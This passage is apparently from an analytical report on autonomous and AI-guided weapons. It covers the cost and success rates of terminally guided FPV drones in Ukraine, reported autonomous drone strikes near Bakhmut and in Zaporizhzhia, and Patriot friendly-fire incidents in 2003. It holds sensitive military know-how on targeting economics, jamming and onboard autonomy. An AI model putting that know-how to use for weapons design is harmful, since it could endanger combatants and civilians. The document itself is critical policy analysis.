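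A crew that stops after its first hit will often use fewer drones than it brought. If *p* is each drone's success rate, the crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, or 6.7 at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. This roughly matches CSIS's report that one or two guided drones can often achieve the objective for each target, instead of eight or nine.

The Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy sold a drone with The Fourth Law's module for about $448 in September 2025, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Azhnyuk said the module added roughly 10% to the price, so the same drone without it would have cost about $407. The 30% and 60% rows below apply The Fourth Law's claims of twofold and fourfold increases to a starting rate of 15%.

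| Drone and success rate | Drones needed for a 90% chance of a hit | Average drones per hit | Average cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 15% | 15 | 6.7 | $2,700 |
| Ordinary with a skilled pilot, 40% | 5 | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| Guided, 30% | 7 | 3.3 | $1,500 |
| Guided, 60% | 3 | 1.7 | $750 |
| Guided, 75% | 2 | 1.3 | $600 |

At these prices, guidance is worth buying even if the company has greatly exaggerated its performance. A drone that costs 10% more pays for itself if its hit rate rises by a tenth, from 15% to 16.5%. A drone with the same module and a thermal camera for night attacks costs 48,000 hryvnias, more than twice the price of the Vyriy drone, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

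The table assumes that every hit stops the target. If only half of the guided hits disabled a tank, a crew would need an average of 2.7 drones instead of 1.3 at a 75% success rate.

Fewer attempts also mean the crew spends less time in danger. If preparing and flying each drone takes 20 minutes, an average of 6.7 attempts takes more than two hours, and an average of 1.3 takes less than half an hour. CSIS also says, without giving a figure, that the enemy has less opportunity to locate a crew and strike back when the crew needs fewer attempts. Nearly all of this protection comes from flying fewer missions, because guidance usually takes over for less than a minute of each flight and so hardly allows the crew to leave any earlier.

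The crew is no safer if its commander uses the saved time to attack more targets. The drivers who deliver drones could benefit more reliably. At a 15% hit rate, a brigade that uses 1,000 drones a month, as Saint's did, gets about 150 hits. At 75%, it could get the same number of hits with 200 drones, and its drivers would have far fewer to carry along roads that Russian drones patrol.

These calculations all hold only if attempts are independent, so that one miss does not make the next more likely. But the same jammer, fog bank or row of trees may stop every drone that a crew sends. Suppose fog makes guidance useless on one day in five, and on the other four days it works 94% of the time. The average success rate is still about 75%, but a second drone raises the chance of a hit only to about 80%, and further drones barely increase it. A crew facing fog or a well-placed jammer may do better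 to wait or change its method than to launch again.

### Lost locks, decoys and poor visibility

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, was much less optimistic than the people Bondar interviewed. It concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI-guided drones at scale. Both armies had trouble with the technology and turned to fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked.

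The institute describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If the software loses the vehicle and locks on to something else, the drone attacks an object nobody chose, and the pilot cannot stop it if the link is down. Software that recognises vehicles is less likely to confuse one with debris, but it could still switch from one truck to a similar one beside it.

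A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing guided drones for almost two years gave a similar account in May 2025, saying the technology was still "raw" and crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones had difficulty following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Two months earlier, CSIS had reported that recognition worked at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, since many FPV drones still use cheap analogue video with poor resolution.

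The manufacturer's experience is a good reason to doubt that a typical Ukrainian crew reached 75% in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because six companies passed the ministry's test, in which drones had to lock on to a moving vehicle from 500 metres. That task combines two things the manufacturer said such drones could not do well.

Jamming early in the flight is another weakness, and it is harder to fix with a better camera. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near targets, which made it hard for crews to keep a connection after launch. Terminal guidance cannot help if the pilot never sees a target. Cruise control may carry the drone through a narrow strip of jamming, but the pilot needs video again on the other side.

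CSIS acknowledges that fog, rain, snow and darkness can hide a target from the camera. Its account of decoys is less consistent. The summary presents AI as a way to counter decoys that fool the human eye, while the main text names decoys as one of the most pressing problems for target recognition. Terminal guidance alone does nothing to solve that problem, because if the pilot marks an inflatable tank, the software will steer the drone into it.

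### How widely Ukraine uses it

CSIS counts 10,000 drones with AI guidance among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, or about one in 200. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

Use has grown greatly since then. DroneXL cites a report that Ukrainian factories fit The Fourth Law's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine was producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, or 375,000 a month. At that rate, 20,000 to 90,000 modules a month would equip about 5% to 24% of the drones. Other companies also make guidance modules, so the overall share is probably higher. DroneXL describes last-mile targeting as standard practice across the FPV fleet by October 2025, which seems inconsistent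 with these figures unless the other companies supply most of the modules.

In July 2026 the drone maker Skyfall and the software company Auterion began delivering 50,000 guided Shrike drones to Ukraine, paid for by Germany (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). The order equals only about four days of Ukraine's FPV production at the 2025 rate. Azhnyuk, whose company benefits from the shift to guided drones, says in EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that shortages of fibre-optic cable are also pushing units towards them.

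The defence ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, and the increase could be due entirely to more guided drones rather than better ones. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) adds that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones and that units could choose from 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace.

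Guidance has also spread to larger drones with a much longer range. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026, up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Axe thinks this may prove decisive, and argues that guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that left Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team, disillusioned with the drones in early 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's conclusion about scale was fair when it was published but is now out of date.

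### What is left for full autonomy to gain

Supporters of autonomous weapons often cite jamming and the skill needed to hit a moving vehicle. Terminal guidance solves much of both problems while a person still picks the target. If it raises the success rate from 15% to 75%, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from 6.7 to 1.3. A perfect weapon would still need one drone per hit, so at most 5.7 could be saved, and guidance saves 5.3 of them. At 30%, the bottom of The Fourth Law's range, it saves 3.3, more than half of the possible saving.

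Letting a drone choose its own targets would not prevent some of the remaining failures, such as those caused by fog or a warhead that doesn't explode. The success rates in the CSIS study are therefore evidence for semi-autonomous drones, but they do not show that a drone that chose its own targets would hit more often.

Guidance saves much less labour, because a pilot still spends most of the mission flying the drone to the area and searching for a target. Software on Ukraine's Lyutyi drone already does some of this flying without choosing what to attack. It can fly parts of the route to a target more than 1,000 kilometres away, but a person mostly steers the final approach.

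The Fourth Law plans to automate flying and targeting in stages. The next stage after terminal guidance is a drone that drops a bomb by itself and then returns control to the pilot. The company is also working on target identification, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. Only target identification could take the choice of target away from a person. With the rest, a pilot could still send a drone to a place on the map, look at the picture when it arrived, and mark a target.

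A drone that finishes an attack after a person picks the target would still fail if no usable picture could reach the pilot. A drone that selects its own target could still attack, which is the clearest advantage of further autonomy, but no person would check what the software had identified. In 2025 Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that every branch of the Ukrainian military she had spoken to considered the number of false alarms too high to allow this. In one case, software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave the decision to a machine.

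## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces fighting the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar had attacked his retreating troops in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel described the drone as an autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link, but did not say that it had killed anyone in that mode. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator always has to choose the target. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), reports from Ukraine in 2023 suggested that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked tanks and other vehicles without human help, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

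Since then, a Ukrainian drone maker has described a test in which autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers, and Ukrainian investigators have blamed an autonomous Russian drone for the deaths of three civilians.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy told the magazine New Scientist about the test at a Ukrainian embassy press event. A military unit near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres towards the front line in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no data link, so nobody could watch or stop the attack.

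The unit then sent piloted drones to check the area, and they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Lrytas reports that no recording shows the quadcopters hitting them. The unit concluded that its drones were responsible based on what lay there afterwards. That is a reasonable guess, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers and wrecking trucks around Chasiv Yar. Pictures of the same ground from just before the launch would make the claim much stronger, but Kokhanovskyy did not mention any.

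In this account, people decided to attack whatever was in a certain area at a certain time, and software picked out the soldiers and the truck. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw, so the unit must have relied on only Russians being in the area. Its information about the area was at least ten minutes old when the search began, and a person can walk about 800 metres in that time.

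Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not at the test. He did not name the unit, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, as dev.ua identifies him as a co-owner of the company Aero Center, and Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Still, he was describing something that Ukraine reportedly forbids, and if he had invented the test to promote his business, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck.

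The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024, based on Kokhanovskyy's statement that it took place two years earlier. But he also said it happened during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in summer 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was on the offensive at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a smaller local counterattack, or he may have misremembered the year.

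Later writers have dropped most of these doubts. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, presents it as established fact that "a swarm of ten machines" killed at least two combatants. The word "swarm" can suggest that the drones coordinated their attacks, which Kokhanovskyy did not claim; ten drones that cannot communicate with each other may all attack the same truck.

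### What the test did not compare

Even if the ten quadcopters did everything Kokhanovskyy said, they hit at most three targets. If the soldiers were in the truck, one drone may have done all the damage. Ten ordinary piloted drones with a 15% success rate would hit one or two targets on average, and three or more about 18% of the time. An ordinary FPV team might therefore have achieved the same result, which is well below what supporters of terminal guidance claim for drones whose pilots choose the target.

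This comparison is rough because nobody has said how many Russians were in the area. The two soldiers and the truck that the drones found could have been the only targets there or a small part of a whole company. A proper test would have required sending piloted drones against a similar area on the same day and counting the targets in both areas beforehand.

The piloted drones that checked the results reached the area and sent back usable pictures, so jamming did not prevent piloted flight there, at least by the time they arrived. Pilots might have been able to attack the same soldiers and truck. But an attack drone has to dive into the jamming around its target, while a surveillance drone can stay high, where the signal is better.

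Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine never used the method more widely. According to Tom's Hardware, an academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. Poor results would explain why the unit stopped, but so would the reported ban or a commander's fear of hitting Ukrainian soldiers.

### The Molniya attack on Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing attack drone that a pilot normally flies by radio. On July 1, 2026, the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews reported that one without any control antenna had struck a target in Ukraine, citing Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian military and is known by his call sign, "Flash". Two days later, according to 24 Kanal, he said that Russia had begun using an autonomous version on a large scale against the city of Zaporizhzhia,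 and that drone detectors, which pick up a drone's radio transmissions, did not work on it.

Beskrestnov had seen something similar before. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, from autumn 2025, he described a captured Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals and could find targets by itself.

On the afternoon of July 6, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, said that day that a drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars. He reported two people dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student,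 Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Seven weeks later The New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with air defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage. The interviewees said that the drone was one of about six flying together and that none was transmitting. The drone's operators had sent it towards the petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, was supposed to choose the exact target once it got close. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports.

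Ivan Fedorov instead said that a drone hit the station itself. He spoke within hours of the attack and may have been imprecise. Another drone from the group may also have reached the grounds. The difference matters because a drone's crash into a wall doesn't establish what it would have attacked.

### What investigators found and what they inferred

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, Ukrainian officials drew their conclusions from the wreckage of the fatal drone and other Molniyas that struck the city.

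| What investigators reported finding | What they inferred | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A video camera but no antenna | Nobody was steering the drone | A fibre-optic drone needs no antenna either, though its cable spool would normally be in the wreckage |
| No radio signals from the group | The drones flew without operators | They might have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | The computer made the targeting decisions | The same computer can navigate, or track a target that a person has chosen |
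| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could check its route by comparing them with the view from its camera | Navigation does not require choosing a target |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | The drone would pick a propane tank by itself | The drone may not have recognised a tank before it crashed |

The code is the strongest evidence of autonomy, and investigators could read it because nobody had encrypted the computer. Without the code, a Molniya with a computer and no antenna might only have been navigating by camera. *Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons*, a November 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian technology site AIN, reports that some Molniyas navigate this way using a module called Susanin. It can run on a computer about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. The Jetson Orin is more powerful and can also detect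 and classify possible targets.

Even the code establishes only what the drone could do. A record made during the July 6 flight could show whether the software found a tank and turned the drone towards it before the crash, but investigators have not described such a record.

Outsiders could check only part of this. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other Molniyas that had failed to explode properly, and that the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Insider reports that Nvidia recognised its product in the photographs and said it does not sell the computer in Russia, although resellers offer it. The account of what the code contained comes only from Ukrainian officials and the experts they allowed to see it.

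They have an interest in portraying Russian weapons as frightening. But their account fits what Beskrestnov reported before anyone died, so it was not made up after the attack. The drone was more likely than not flying without a pilot and carrying software for choosing what to hit.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. She also called the Nvidia chip "the best proof" that Russia was testing such weapons, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026). The chip alone is weaker proof than the code, since other machines use the same computer for many ordinary tasks. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes more cautiously that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in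 the loop.

### Who chose the petrol station

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike". But in this attack, a person reportedly decided to strike a particular petrol station and left the software to choose what to hit there.

Whether that makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only refined the aim, much as some anti-ship missiles pick out part of a ship. That would make the drone closer to a semi-autonomous weapon. If the target was a propane tank, nobody had selected it individually. Kokhanovskyy's test is a clearer example of an autonomous attack because nobody had selected the soldiers or the truck at all, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

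Russia didn't need a drone that could choose its own targets to hit a petrol station, because a petrol station does not move. The Molfar study points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating in the 1980s by comparing stored pictures of the ground with the view below them. A drone that navigated the same way could have flown to the station's coordinates and exploded, though recognising a propane tank would have helped it start a bigger fire.

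### What killed the three people, and whether a pilot could have saved them

The drone crashed because it did not get past a building. Nothing in the published account suggests that it mistook a person or a house for a propane tank, which would have been a failure of target recognition. The crash was deadly because someone had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and people were sheltering close to where it hit.

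A pilot with clear video might well have steered around the building. But radio signals are often weak between tall buildings, and a pilot who lost the video at the last moment could have hit the same wall. Terminal guidance, in which a pilot marks a target such as a tank from a distance and software flies the rest of the way, would not necessarily have helped either, because the software would also have needed to avoid the building. Better obstacle avoidance could have prevented the crash without putting a person back in control.

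Avoiding the building might not have saved anyone. The pilot would still have been trying to blow up propane tanks, and the fire could have killed the same people, others, or nobody. In June a drone set fire to liquefied gas tanks at another petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and injured one employee, according to UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region*.

A pilot could have seen the people and turned away, which the Molniya could not do, though it is unclear whether a Russian pilot would have. UNN reported that a drone hit another petrol station in the city three days after the attack, killing one person and injuring three. On August 3 a drone injured three more people at a Zaporizhzhia station, and a strike on a station in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region killed three, including an eight-year-old child, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on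 petrol station in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026).

It is unclear whether those weapons had pilots, but people must have chosen the pattern of attacks. A decision not to attack petrol stations would have saved the three people killed on July 6 more reliably than a pilot would have. ZMINA also cites a United Nations count of at least 293 civilians killed by Russian strikes in June alone, so autonomous drones account for very few of the known civilian deaths so far.

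A drone that emits no radio signal poses a separate danger to civilians because people nearby may have less time to take cover if detectors cannot pick it up. Adding a pilot would restore the detectors' warning only if the pilot controlled the drone by radio instead of by cable.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea, and newer weapons

Ukraine is also testing weapons that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing them in Russian-annexed Crimea. In late August Meduza wrote that no deaths had been reported from these test attacks.

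This is the most direct statement by a senior Ukrainian politician that such tests take place. The tests are hard to judge, though, because Meduza's account of the statement does not give the type of drone, the number of flights, the kinds of target or whether an operator could intervene. No deaths were reported, but some could have been missed, because Russia controls the territory and a drone without a link sends back no video. It is unclear how the tests fit with Ukraine's reported ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack. The government may have made an exception for tests or for certain targets, or changed the rule.

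Crimea is a sensible place for Ukraine to try this. It is so far behind the front that a radio link to a low-flying drone is hard to maintain, and Ukraine has no trenches there that a drone could attack by mistake. But the tests put the many civilians who live in Crimea at greater risk than Ukrainian soldiers.

In March 2026 soldiers of the Khartiia Brigade described their Bumblebee drones, which are made by Swift Beat, a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. LB.ua reports that the drones' AI can pick out a particular target from a large stored set, lock on to it and finish the attack. The drones can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. The brigade's description does not make clear whether a person always confirms the target first, so the Bumblebee could be semi-autonomous or autonomous.

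Russia, too, seems to be extending the technology. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence said on August 12 that it had found a Jetson Orin computer made in March 2025 in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Molfar's study describes Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can search for objects and choose which to attack. As with the Molniya, finding the computer does not establish which of these functions the Russians used.

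### What a drone gains by choosing its own target

The fairest comparison is with a fibre-optic drone and with one that has terminal guidance.

| | Fibre-optic drone | Terminal guidance over a radio link | Autonomous drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot needs a picture | Until impact | Until the pilot marks the target | Never |
| Signal the enemy can trace to the crew | None from the drone's link | Yes, while the pilot is flying | None from the drone |
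| Pilots needed to fly ten drones at once | Ten | Ten | None |
| Someone can stop the attack | Yes, while the cable holds | Only if the link still works | No |
| Crew learns the result | It sees the flight up to impact | Only up to the loss of video | Only if something else looks |

Autonomous drones and drones controlled through a cable can both avoid jamming and radio tracking. Autonomy has an advantage when a cable would be too short or likely to snag and jamming is too heavy for a pilot to get even one clear look at the target. Such a mission is hard to carry out any other way, unless the target is stationary and the army already knows where it is.

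In its study, Molfar argues that Russia is interested in such drones because they can attack moving targets. An army needs only coordinates to hit a fixed object far behind the front. To attack a truck on a road there, it normally has to keep a pilot connected to the drone through a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of relays. A drone that searches the road by itself doesn't need that connection, so it helps an army with poor communications more than one whose crews can stay connected. In 2026, Ukraine was already hitting supply convoys deep behind Russian lines with guided drones whose operators chose the targets.

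Launching many drones at once is the clearest practical gain. If one pilot had flown Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters to the target area one after another, the outward flights alone would have taken about 100 minutes. Doing it in ten minutes would have required ten trained pilots and ten working links. Autonomous drones can all leave together, and no pilot has to stay behind an antenna during the flight. The launch crew may be no safer, though, particularly if it has to send drones in waves, as Russia did at Zaporizhzhia.

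The computer costs a few hundred dollars. Molfar's study argues that with drones this cheap and numerous, even a 25% error rate would not matter. That is true if the errors are missed enemy vehicles, since another drone may find them, but not if drones attack the wrong things, because sending more drones then produces more wrong attacks.

How much harm targeting errors cause depends on what is in the area. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software recognises 75% of military vehicles and mistakes 25% of civilian vehicles for military ones. About 98% of the vehicles it flags will be military on a road with 95 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, but only about 14% will be on a road with 5 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones. The same software could therefore be tolerable on a battlefield empty of civilians and disastrous on an ordinary road. Whoever chooses the area may have more influence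 over who dies than the engineer who improves the software.

Once the drones are on their way, though, nobody can call off the attack, even if an ambulance drives into the area or the Russians there try to surrender. Commanders also learn little from such an attack. After the Bakhmut test, the unit had to send piloted drones to find out what its autonomous ones had done, so it still needed a pilot and a working link. If jamming had been too heavy for any piloted drone, the unit might have launched ten more autonomous drones at an area that was already empty. Small Wars Journal adds that without video or operator logs, investigators would struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible for it.

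Autonomous drones can also reveal more to the enemy when they fail than remotely piloted ones. Ukraine recovered maps and the list of objects to search for from Molniyas that did not explode properly, which could help it build better decoys or protect likely targets. Russia could prevent this by encrypting the drones' computers.

The danger to an army's own soldiers is harder to fix. A commander using drones that attack everything they see must know that no friendly soldier is in the search area or will enter it before the drones arrive. This can be very hard to know near the front, where small groups of infantry walk for hours to reach scattered positions. For this reason, the Ukrainian company DevDroid has not given its remotely controlled machine guns an automatic firing option, though they can detect and track people automatically. Vadym, a member of its staff, told the BBC that the software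 might not be able to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian, since they may be wearing the same uniform. He said the company could switch on automatic firing but first needed to hear more from soldiers about when it would be safe.

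## Automatic defences against missiles and drones

Although DevDroid is wary of automatic fire, warship crews have accepted it for decades because an object that comes over the horizon at hundreds of metres per second and heads straight for the ship is very probably a missile. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) names two American systems that defend ships and bases in this way: Phalanx, and Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM). They protect soldiers' lives, usually including those of the people who switch them on.

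### How the systems work

Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, mounted on a warship. The crew decides when to switch it on, in which directions it may fire, and whether a person must approve each attack. In automatic mode, the radar detects an approaching object and a computer checks whether its speed and course match those of a missile about to hit the ship. If they do, the gun fires about 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the bullets and the missile so that the computer can correct the aim. A sailor can order the gun to stop. In manual mode, the system works the same way, but the gun fires only when someone presses the button. C-RAM, a land-based system, uses much the same gun to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs.

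Patriot, an American missile system, defends a much larger area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks everything in its field of view, and its computer sorts the tracks into classes. In one mode the crew launches each interceptor missile, which makes Patriot a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definitions. In the other mode it launches interceptors unless someone stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

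Tanks and other armoured vehicles can carry active protection systems. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* groups these with shipboard guns as autonomous weapons for "tactical defense". Small radars on the vehicle detect a rocket or missile, a computer works out whether it will hit, and if so, a launcher destroys it close to the vehicle, often with a burst of metal fragments. The crew's main decision is when to switch the system on. The fragments that protect the crew can injure friendly infantry walking beside the vehicle.

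### How much time a person has

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. If the radar is 15 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 25 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the interceptor also needs time to reach the missile:

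*time to decide = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time*

Suppose the radar and computer need 5 seconds to establish a track, the interceptor averages 600 metres per second, and it must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The crew then has about 53 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 9 seconds to decide about the faster one.

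In 53 seconds, a trained person can examine the track, check whether a friendly aircraft should be there, and approve the launch. But if six of the slower missiles arrive together, one operator has only about 9 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to check anything. A late response leaves the ship undefended if the system requires approval, and may kill a friendly pilot if the system fires unless someone objects.

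| Threat | Distance | Speed | Time to impact | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower anti-ship missile | 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | Decide, if few missiles arrive at once |
| Faster anti-ship missile | 25 km | 900 m/s | 28 s | Usually only veto |
| Slower missile within gun range | 1.5 km | 300 m/s | 5 s | Veto, if already watching and ready |
| Faster missile within gun range | 1.5 km | 900 m/s | 1.7 s | Neither, in practice |
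| Rocket-propelled grenade | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.33 s | Neither |

A person takes roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second to react to an expected signal, even without judging what it means. A vehicle crew's only useful decision against a rocket-propelled grenade is therefore to switch on the protection system before the attack. A remotely controlled launcher would be too slow to protect the crew even with a perfect data link, so the protection depends on the system firing autonomously.

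### The British Tornado

Patriot defends against threats that often allow more time. In 2003, that did not prevent it from killing three allied aircrew in two incidents.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, an American Patriot battery shot it down, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

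The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The track seemed to be heading straight for the crew. They checked it with "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which sends a signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. They received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

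The inquiry found that the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was much too broad. It covered the many types available worldwide, instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado matched it.

The IFF check should have exposed the mistake, but it failed in two ways. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. This may have made the codes harder to get, and it left the battery's crew without a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

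The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army site, gives a figure of three minutes, but that runs from the classification to the Tornado's destruction and may include the interceptor's flight and time before the crew began considering whether to fire. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and included little practice with false alarms.

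The Register (2004) quotes a British defence minister's report that blamed "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The inquiry described the troops as fully trained. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a soldier can finish training without having fought in a war. The crew did what it had been trained to do, so the fault lay largely with the training.

A person launched this missile. The crew had formal control and more time than a ship's crew would have against a fast missile, but got almost all its information about the target from the computer that had misclassified it.

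### The American F/A-18

On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, White's aircraft was one of two that had bombed targets in Baghdad and were flying south. An American early-warning aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot tracked them too, but listed them as unknown because nobody had matched its tracks with those from the early-warning aircraft.

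Patriot then classified the leading F/A-18 as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending. The operator ordered the launchers into "operate" mode, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. The operator had not looked at the track information before giving the order, or followed the earlier reports that the aircraft was friendly. White saw the missile coming and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

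The April 2 case looks more like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, than the Tornado case does. The crew in the Tornado case at least tried an independent check, while the operator on April 2 did not use the useful information available. Laboratory experiments can test this tendency more directly than accidents can, because many things usually go wrong together in an accident.

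Changing the mode was the last human decision before the launch. The operator may have seen this as readying the launchers, but it also allowed the launchers to fire at the track already on the screen. The attack is hard to classify because a person gave the order that led to it but had not examined the particular target.

### Changes after the deaths

American commanders responded by barring Patriot crews from using the fully automatic modes and telling pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. According to Trench Art, the army also promised to fix Patriot.

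The ban on automatic firing addressed the F/A-18 shootdown, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew launched that missile themselves. The unencrypted IFF might have saved it if the battery had loaded the codes. The officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and changing the Tornado so that a cockpit light would warn of every kind of IFF failure. The inquiry also called for closer coordination between flight planners and airspace controllers, because the Tornado's route had been planned without considering where the Patriots were.

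These measures did not eliminate friendly fire. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

Even a very accurate system can make such mistakes when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose a force's radars track 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, identify every missile correctly, and mistake one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. Two of the 12 objects identified as missiles would be friendly aircraft. If the system fired at all 12, one in six of its attacks would be on its own side, even though it had identified 99.98% of the friendly flights correctly.

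### Control before the trigger pull

CNA uses the F/A-18 case to argue that debates about autonomous weapons focus too narrowly on who fires the weapon. People had shaped the result long before the operator changed the mode. Planners had put the Patriots in the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad, without setting up safe corridors for aircraft returning to base. The early-warning crew had not worked with the Patriot crews to build a shared picture of the sky. Army training had not taught operators to keep comparing their tracks with other available information. The battery also did not discuss its decision to attack with a higher headquarters that might have known more.

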